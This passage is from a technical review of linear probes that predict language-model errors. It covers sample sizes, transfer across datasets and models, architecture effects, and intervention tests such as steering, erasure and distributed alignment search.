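On GPT-2, the centroid rule reached an AUC of 0.60 with five labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. The paper reports that 25 labels recover 90% of the AUC from the full data, but they recover only about 70% of the improvement over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

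Building a balanced sample also takes much more labelling than its size suggests. A balanced set of 25 contains about 12 wrong answers. To find that many, a researcher has to label about 120 answers if the model is wrong 10% of the time, and about 1,200 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted difference-of-means probes to the models' errors. Probes fitted to 160 trivia questions predicted errors well, and those fitted to 2,560 did as well as those fitted to the full 48,540. Probes on larger models needed fewer questions. These results are averages over ten runs at each sample size, so a single probe fitted to 160 questions could do noticeably better or worse.

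They take the small number of questions needed as support for the view that correctness is a linear feature. This support is weak because a difference of means estimates only two averages, so it can stabilize after few questions even if a curved boundary would separate the classes much better.

### Directions from different samples

None of the error-probe studies described so far compares the directions that ridge, principal components and PLS learn from separate samples of the same error labels, so it is unknown how closely real error probes match the pattern in cases A and B.

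In a related study of next-token loss, Carmichael trained 20 linear probes on layer 11 of GPT-2, each from different random starting weights. After he controlled for output confidence and activation length, the probes' scores had an average correlation of 0.282 with the loss (standard deviation 0.001). The average rank correlation between two probes' scores was 0.993.

All 20 probes were trained on the same activations and labels. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty has one best solution, so different starting weights should lead to nearly the same probe. The agreement between probes shows that the training procedure is reliable, but another sample of text might give a different direction.

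Agreement between starting points can also be high when a probe has found very little. Among 13 models from several families, Llama 3.2 3B has the highest agreement, 0.998, and the weakest signal, 0.091. Carmichael likewise warns that probes trained on too few tokens give precise estimates that are too low. In a more relevant test, he resampled whole documents 30 times for Qwen 2.5 7B and found a correlation of 0.238, with a 95% interval from 0.215 to 0.270. This test measures how stable the probe's accuracy is, but not how stable its direction is.

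### From TruthfulQA to other datasets

A probe that is accurate on new questions from the dataset it was trained on can still fail on another dataset. Cho and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2-7B's activations for TruthfulQA, then tested them, without retraining, on science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and fact checking (FEVER).

| Probe | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | FEVER |
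|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,584 coordinates | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Five PLS components | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the full probe memorises patterns specific to TruthfulQA. This fits the earlier analysis of low-variance directions, in which a fitted probe can have large weights that do little harm until a new dataset shifts the activations. PLS may not be the only remedy, because a stronger ridge penalty also reduces those weights, but the comparison doesn't include one.

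The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 0.68 instead of 0.61 for CommonsenseQA and 0.72 instead of 0.79 for FEVER, again for Qwen2-7B trained on TruthfulQA. These differences of 0.07 are at least half as large as the gain from PLS.

A probe's performance can be stable on its training dataset but vary widely on others. When Cho and colleagues repeated their transfer experiments with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the AUC was below 0.01 on the training dataset. On other datasets, it was about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B.

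The most striking failure was on HaluEval, a dataset of questions and passages with answers, some of which are hallucinated. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 there, worse than guessing, while probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98 or 0.99. The directions for the two datasets had an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.08.

A cosine this low could mean that the datasets need different directions, or that the estimates of both directions are noisy. Comparing separate samples within each dataset would help to distinguish these explanations, because approximately

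measured cosine = true cosine × √(cosine within dataset 1 × cosine within dataset 2)

For example, if probes trained on two separate samples of the same dataset had a cosine of 0.3, for each dataset, a measured cosine of 0.08 between datasets would imply a true cosine of about 0.27. The paper doesn't give the cosines within datasets.

The GPT-2 results also give reason to doubt that the HaluEval probes detect correctness. Probes on GPT-2 reach an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval but only 0.58 on SciQ, even when trained on SciQ. Such a small model is unlikely to represent the truth so much better in one dataset than in the other. The HaluEval probes may instead detect the length or style of the hallucinated answers, and TruthfulQA's wrong answers may differ from its right ones in the opposite way.

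### Training on several datasets

Joint training can improve transfer. Cho and colleagues trained probes on three datasets together and tested them on a fourth. The table gives average AUCs over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
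| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |

All five instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests) improve substantially, while the GPT-2 models barely improve. The GPT-2 models are also the smallest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning, as the paper acknowledges.

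The paper attributes the gain to several datasets constraining the direction better than one. But joint training also supplies more labels and makes it more likely that one training dataset resembles the test dataset. SciQ and CommonsenseQA, for example, both come from multiple-choice questions with plausible wrong options. For Llama-3.2-3B, joint training raised the AUC on these two datasets by 0.24 and 0.23, while the reported average implies a slight fall on FEVER. Training on one similar dataset, with the same total number of labels, would show how much the variety of datasets contributes.

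### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found much better transfer from a single dataset. They learned a direction from TriviaQA for each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | AUC across the six models |
|---|---|
| New TriviaQA questions | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73 to 0.88 |
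| Simple arithmetic | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Winners of Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50 to 0.60 |

The direction therefore fails on word problems that need several steps, but not on mathematics in general, possibly because the probe is applied to the activation before the model has worked through any of the steps. However, directions learned from GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of its questions correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia direction, so the activations do contain some advance information about these errors along a different direction.

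The wording of the questions can't explain the successful transfer by itself. As a baseline, the researchers trained a classifier on a separate model's text embeddings of the questions. This classifier beat the trivia direction on new TriviaQA questions for five of the six models, but scored only 0.34 to 0.53 on simple arithmetic.

Directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, and TriviaQA's direction transferred best overall. The researchers suggest this is because trivia covers so many subjects. Their sample-size results support this explanation, since 2,560 trivia questions were enough and every other dataset has more than that.

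A probe with a good AUC on a new dataset may still need a new cut-off before it can be used there. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUC of 0.84 on cities. But with a cut-off chosen on trivia, it classified only 50% of the city questions correctly, compared with 77% for a direction and cut-off learned from cities. If every score rises by the same amount on a new dataset, the AUC stays the same but the old cut-off no longer works. A user would need some marked answers from the new dataset to choose a new one.

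### Why the transfer results disagree

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUCs were above 0.5, which seems to favour a general error direction, but the transferred probes rarely did better than a simple measure of output confidence, the lowest raw score the model gave to any token of the exact answer. The exceptions were mainly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense.

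The three studies differ in several ways that affect transfer.

| | Cho and colleagues | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Orgad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | Benchmark | Model | Model |
| Activation read at | End of the answer | End of the question | Exact answer |
| Training questions | Popular misconceptions | Varied trivia | Each of ten datasets in turn |
| Refusals to answer | None | Count as wrong | Excluded |
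| AUC below 0.5 | Counts as failure | Counts as failure | Counts as transfer, after reversal |

How a paper treats AUCs below 0.5 can completely change the conclusion. Orgad and colleagues report the larger of the AUC and 1 minus the AUC, to include cases where the signal is reversed. This rule would change Llama-3.2-1B's score on HaluEval from 0.18 to 0.82. It would also give a useless probe an average score slightly above 0.5. Reversal is reasonable for studying whether two datasets share a direction, but a user can't know when to reverse a probe without labels from the new dataset.

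Counting refusals as wrong probably improves the trivia direction's results. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that questions the model answered with "I don't know" lay at the low end of the direction, below most other wrong answers. A direction that predicts these refusals could perform well on many factual datasets without distinguishing right answers from confident mistakes.

Output confidence may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Confident answers to ordinary questions are usually right, so a direction related to confidence should transfer from one set of these questions to another. Confidence is a poor guide to correctness on TruthfulQA, so a probe trained on that dataset is unlikely to rely on it and may transfer badly. This would also explain why transferred probes rarely beat an output-based measure.

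This explanation is untested, because no study has varied these choices one at a time. A direct test would be to train probes on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA with the same model, activation position and rule for marking answers, then measure transfer before and after controlling for confidence. Current evidence supports transfer between similar factual tasks much better than it supports a universal error direction.

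### Differences between architectures

The signal may be much weaker in some models than in others. Carmichael compared eight sizes of Pythia, a family of models with the same tokenizer and similar training. For each size, he trained a new probe to predict next-token loss and measured the correlation that remained after controlling for confidence and activation length.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Remaining correlation |
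|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 |

The 410M and 1.4B models, the two with 24 layers and 16 heads, have by far the weakest signals. A version of the 1.4B model trained on deduplicated text gives 0.100. Probing other layers didn't restore the signal, and nonlinear probes reached only 0.14 for the 410M model and 0.17 for the 1.4B model.

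Carmichael concludes that the architecture determines whether the signal survives training. The pattern is suggestive, but it depends on very few models. Two of the 28 pairs in the table have matching layers and heads, so the two lowest scores would belong to a matching pair about 7% of the time by chance. Carmichael's test gives 3.6%, but it treats this pair as if he had chosen it before seeing the results.

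The 1.4B model's correlation was 0.314 after 1,000 training steps. It later fell, recovered temporarily at step 64,000 and ended at 0.106, while the model's next-word predictions kept improving. The final value may therefore depend on when training happened to stop. Training the same architecture several times from different starting weights would show how much of the difference between models is due to architecture.

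Other families don't follow the same rule. The correlation is 0.286 for Llama 3.2 1B, but only 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B. It is 0.313 for Mistral 7B, which is similar in shape to Llama 3.1 8B, so differences in training must matter as well. The correlation also depends on the text. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it is 0.255 with Wikipedia text and −0.029 when Carmichael trained the probe on web text.

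Probes may still predict wrong answers when the signal for next-token loss is weak. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues' probe reaches an AUC of 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B, the highest of the 11 models they tested. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia direction reaches 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B on new trivia questions. Neither study controls for output confidence, so these probes may partly detect the information that Carmichael removes.

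### Moving a probe to another model

A probe's weights generally don't work on another model. Cho and colleagues applied a GPT-2 probe to GPT-2 Medium and got an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium under the same procedure. A GPT-2 Medium probe applied to GPT-2 got 0.50. Transferring probes between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B gave AUCs of 0.44 to 0.48, even after a projection to the same number of dimensions.

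This is expected because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Even two models with activations of the same size could represent correctness in the same way but along unrelated coordinates. Using one model's probe on the other therefore requires a learned conversion between their activations.

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, build such a conversion into an error detector called ACT-ViT. A separate linear adapter for each language model converts its activations to a common size, and a shared neural network then reads activations from many layers and tokens. For a new language model, they train only the adapter, and they report better results than with standard probes. This still requires marked answers from the new model.

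The best layer and token to probe can also differ between models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained separate logistic probes for different layers and tokens on questions about films. For Mistral-7B, the best position was the first answer token at layer 14. Probes trained at that position on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored about 0.07 lower than probes at those models' own best positions. Part of this gap may be due to chance, because the researchers chose the best positions using test scores.

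## Whether the probe's direction is one the model uses

Accurate prediction doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction. Suppose two activations, x₁ and x₂, have a correlation of 0.99, and the model's later layers use x₁ but don't use x₂. A probe with all its weight on x₂ predicts errors almost as well as a probe on x₁, yet changing x₂ has no effect on the model's answer. Redundant activations can contain many such directions. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and measure the effect on the output.

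A model can also represent something clearly without using it in a particular decision. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender whether or not gender affects its decision (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*).

### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem when they interpreted classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain it with two measurement channels. One contains the signal of interest s plus a strong disturbance d, such as a heartbeat, and the other contains only the disturbance:

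x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the channels gives x₁ − x₂ = s, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Channel x₂ gets as much weight as x₁ although it contains no signal, because it cancels the noise in x₁. For example, let s be 1 for wrong answers and −1 for right ones, and let the noise d be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. Then x₁ alone has an AUC of 0.68 and x₂ alone has 0.5, but their difference separates the answers perfectly.

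*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls a variable like x₂ a suppressor and gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a model can still predict the disease better by adjusting for age.

A channel without signal can even get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, x₁ has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label and x₂ has a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. A lasso penalty may not solve this problem, because a coordinate that cancels noise improves the predictions and so may keep a nonzero weight.

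To find where the signal appears, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into a pattern:

pattern = (covariance matrix of the channels × weights) / variance of the score

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance of one channel with the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score. In the first example, the score is s, which has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so the pattern is (1, 0). Weights and patterns point the same way if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is rarely true of activations.

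For least squares, each channel's covariance with the score equals its covariance with the label. With right-or-wrong labels, the pattern therefore points along the difference of class means. It shows how the activations differ on average between wrong and right answers, but not whether later layers respond to that difference. In a language model, researchers can test decoder weights by intervention, which Emneby and colleagues point out they can't do in neuroimaging.

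### Swapping a value between two inputs

On Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues used prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so that the next digit gives the decade. They took one prompt as the base, perhaps for someone born in the 1920s, and another as the source, perhaps for someone born in the 1980s. For a direction v of length 1, they then changed the base activation to

base + (v·source − v·base) × v

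If the base activation's position along v is 0.4 and the source's is 1.9, the intervention adds 1.5 times v to the base activation and leaves its components orthogonal to v unchanged. If the model uses v to represent birth year, its predicted decade should move from the base person's towards the source person's. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the model's new expected decade and the source's true decade, so lower is better.

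The researchers compared the directions of a least-squares probe and a ridge probe with a direction they trained on the swaps, using distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the intervention loss. The direction isn't trained to predict birth year.

| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
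|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The loss is also 13.7 without any intervention, so swapping values along the least-squares direction does not reduce it. Swapping along either of the other two directions roughly halves the loss but only partly controls the output. The typical miss is still about 2.5 decades (the square root of 6.4), compared with 3.7 without an intervention.

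The other test used the small transformer trained on an artificial process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state, and these three probabilities determine the correct prediction for the next symbol. The researchers therefore know exactly what the network should output after any change to those probabilities.

Because the probabilities add up to 1, a probe for them uses a plane instead of a single direction. Emneby and colleagues changed the activations within that plane until the probe's readings reached chosen values, then compared the network's output with the correct one. The intervention loss was 0.214 for least squares, 0.0020 for ridge and 0.0019 for DAS. The least-squares plane was 89.8 degrees from the DAS plane, and the ridge plane was 28.9 degrees from it.

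Testing a probe on new data isn't enough to show whether the model uses the probe's direction. On Llama, new prompts exposed the least-squares probe's overfitting. But on the small network, the least-squares probe predicted held-out sequences with less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error, even though steering with it had virtually no effect on the output.

### Accurate scores from an inert direction

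The explanation is that least squares gives large weights to directions with little variance. For example, a probe might have a weight of 0.6 on a component that the model uses, and a noise weight of 5 on a component that the model ignores and whose standard deviation is only 0.01. If two inputs differ by 2 on the first component and by 0.01 on the second, the used component changes the score by 1.2 and the ignored one by only 0.05, so the score is mostly reliable.

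The weights, however, point almost entirely along the ignored component. Swapping the two inputs' values along the weights' direction moves the used component by only 0.03 instead of 2, and the output hardly changes.

Emneby and colleagues found an extreme case of this in the small network, where one component had 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. That component's variance was about 10⁻¹⁸, which may be little more than rounding error. On Llama, the weight was spread over many components that had little effect on the output when swapped one at a time.

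Components that have no effect separately could still have one in combination. To test this on Llama, the researchers used DAS to search for the most effective direction within the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights, and found none that worked. Those components contain 34.8% of the probe's squared weight, so the search covered only part of what the probe used. On the small network, a similar search covered more than 99.9% of the squared weight and also found no direction that worked.

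A probe's predictions can come from information the model uses even when the probe's direction is inert. In the worked example, most of the score comes from the component the model uses. Converting the weights to a pattern would recover that component, because multiplying each weight by its component's variance makes the ignored component negligible. A failed swap along the weights is therefore weak evidence about where the probe gets its information.

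### Choosing the penalty by intervention

Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty by its effect on interventions. A researcher fits probes with about a dozen penalties, tests each direction with swaps and keeps the direction with the lowest intervention loss. As the penalty grows, the error on the training data rises steadily, but the intervention loss falls and then rises.

With a very large penalty, the ridge direction approaches the direction of the least-squares pattern. The rise in intervention loss on Llama suggests that this pattern isn't the best direction for interventions either, although the paper doesn't test patterns separately.

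The agreement between ridge and DAS is informative because every ridge candidate was fitted only to predict birth year, and interventions were used only to choose among the candidates. The ridge direction puts little weight on the first principal component, which has about 6,700 times the variance of the ridge direction, so ridge didn't succeed simply by finding a high-variance direction.

Applying this to error probes calls for caution. The experiments cover only one full-sized language model, and both targets are continuous, while most error probes use logistic regression. Emneby and colleagues also report no intervention results on held-out data, which may make DAS in particular look better than it is, because it was trained on the interventions. Their theory explains why least squares tends to find inert directions, but it doesn't prove that ridge finds ones the model uses.

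None of the tests used error labels, and adapting the swap to them isn't straightforward. Swapping in another person's birth year should lead the model to answer with a specific decade, but swapping in the "error" value from a question the model got wrong doesn't imply any specific answer to the new question. Researchers can instead measure whether changing the activations raises or lowers the error rate over many questions.

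### Steering the error rate

Cho and colleagues ran this kind of test on Qwen2-7B. They fitted a correctness direction on 200 TruthfulQA questions and added multiples of it to the activations at layer 20 while the model answered the other 617. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and 52% with the strongest push towards "correct". The error rate varied by 9.1 percentage points in total, compared with less than 1 point when they used a random direction or one at right angles to the learned direction.

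They repeated the test on five other models. Positive numbers in the table mean that pushing in the "correct" direction lowered the error rate.

| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Right-angle direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
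| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The effect is clear for the two Qwen models and Llama-3.2-1B. For Gemma, the learned direction changed the error rate by 2.8 points, less than the control direction at right angles to it did. This is weak evidence, because with 617 questions the difference between two error rates has a standard error of up to about 3 points. The paper reports an effect of 7.3 points for Gemma after subtracting the control, but most of that comes from the control, which moved the error rate the opposite way.

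The marking method is a more serious weakness. An answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the benchmark's correct answers than with its incorrect ones, so steering could change the score by changing the model's wording. In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues compared this rule with a language model judge on 300 freely generated answers. The two agreed so poorly that the researchers declined to report an AUC for free-form answers.

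Even with perfect marking, steering would show only that a push along the direction can change the answers. The strongest push was a quarter of the average activation's length, but in Qwen2-7B an activation's component along an average direction is typically less than 2% of its length, so the push may have produced activations that never occur in normal use. Swaps reduce this risk because they copy values that the model produced for a real input.

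### Erasing the direction

Cho and colleagues also deleted the correctness direction from stored activations and trained new probes on what remained. They used RLACE, which looks for the direction whose removal does most to prevent a linear classifier from predicting the label. On five models, probe AUCs fell from 0.77–0.94 to 0.48–0.51, about the level of guessing.

Removing one direction can leave a least-squares probe with no linear signal to fit, however widely the signal is spread. Removing each activation's component along the difference between the class means gives both classes the same mean activation, so every coordinate has zero covariance with the label. Cho and colleagues therefore state that erasure can't distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one.

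They also tried an older method, INLP, which fits a probe, deletes the direction of its weights and repeats. After 32 rounds, AUCs were still between 0.58 and 0.75. The two-channel example suggests why 32 of these deletions can remove less signal than a single deletion of the pattern's direction. Deleting the direction of the weights (1, −1) replaces both channels with their average, s/2 + d, which still has an AUC of 0.59. Deleting the direction of the pattern (1, 0) leaves only d, which contains no signal. Overfitting may also have caused INLP to delete some useless directions.

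Both erasure results concern what a new probe can detect. Testing whether the model needs the direction would require deleting it while the model generates answers, then counting the errors. If the number of errors didn't change, the result would still be ambiguous, because later layers might get the same information from redundant directions.

### Distributed alignment search on correctness

Cho and colleagues used DAS with 1 to 32 dimensions on five models to estimate how many dimensions correctness occupies. The AUC peaked at 5 dimensions for GPT-2, 1 for GPT-2 Large and 3 for Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect.

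Unlike Emneby and colleagues, Cho and colleagues trained the DAS search to flip a classifier's prediction by swapping parts of stored activations between right and wrong answers. The language model didn't run during the search, so the results show what affects the classifier, not what affects the model's answers.

The peaks are also shallow. Using one dimension gives an AUC within 0.011 of the best for every model, and for Llama-3.2-3B the AUC stays between 0.935 and 0.944 from 1 to 32 dimensions. The small fall at 32 dimensions could be overfitting, as with partial least squares. These results are compatible with a single direction, but they don't bound the number of dimensions the model uses.

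### Does a monitor need a direction the model uses?

A monitor that flags answers for human review doesn't need to influence the model. Haufe and colleagues similarly distinguish a surgeon, who must know where a brain function is located, from the designer of a brain-computer interface, who mainly needs accurate decoding. If a suppressor raises the AUC from 0.68 to 1, a monitor should use it.

Requiring a monitor to read a direction the model uses could make its predictions worse. On Llama, the DAS direction had the strongest effect on the output, but the best linear prediction of birth year from it had an error of 0.69, compared with 0.25 for ridge and about 1 for always guessing the average. Such a monitor could also miss signals that predict an error without causing it, such as a trace that an unfamiliar name in the question might leave in the activations.

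The main reason to use causal directions is that they may keep predicting errors on new kinds of questions. A correlation between errors and an unused direction may exist only in the training dataset, whereas later layers keep responding to the directions they depend on. Noise cancellation can also fail on new questions. If x₂ stopped sharing the disturbance in x₁ and varied independently by the same amount, the AUC of x₁ − x₂ would fall from 1 to 0.63, below the 0.68 of x₁ alone. But a causal direction can also become less informative if the model makes different kinds of mistakes on the new questions.

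Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence for this case in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They studied five tasks, including judging whether an item's price lies between two limits. For each task, they started from a known account of how the model reaches correct answers and used DAS to find the activation directions that represent the key variables. They then tested how well they could predict the model's errors on altered questions, such as ones with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign.

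Huang and colleagues' most successful method, counterfactual simulation, copies a new question's values along these directions into the model's activations for several earlier questions. If the model then tends to give the answer it gave to the new question, that answer probably depends on the variables that matter for the task, so the method predicts that it is correct. They report that this improved average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods, with the clearest advantage on altered questions.

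Counterfactual simulation also runs the model again for each comparison, so its gain doesn't come from the choice of direction alone. Value probing, another of their methods, is closer to an ordinary probe. It measures how close an activation is to the boundary between two values of a causal variable. On altered questions, it also outperformed probes chosen without causal information. Both methods need at least a partial account of how the model solves the task, which is rarely available for open-ended questions.

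It would take less prior knowledge to choose the ridge penalty by how steering along the probe's direction changes the error rate. Researchers could fit the same error probe with a range of penalties, then select one probe by validation AUC and another by steering, using reliably marked answers to measure the error rate. They could then compare the two probes on new datasets. If the one chosen by steering transferred better, that would be a practical reason to monitor errors with a direction the model uses.
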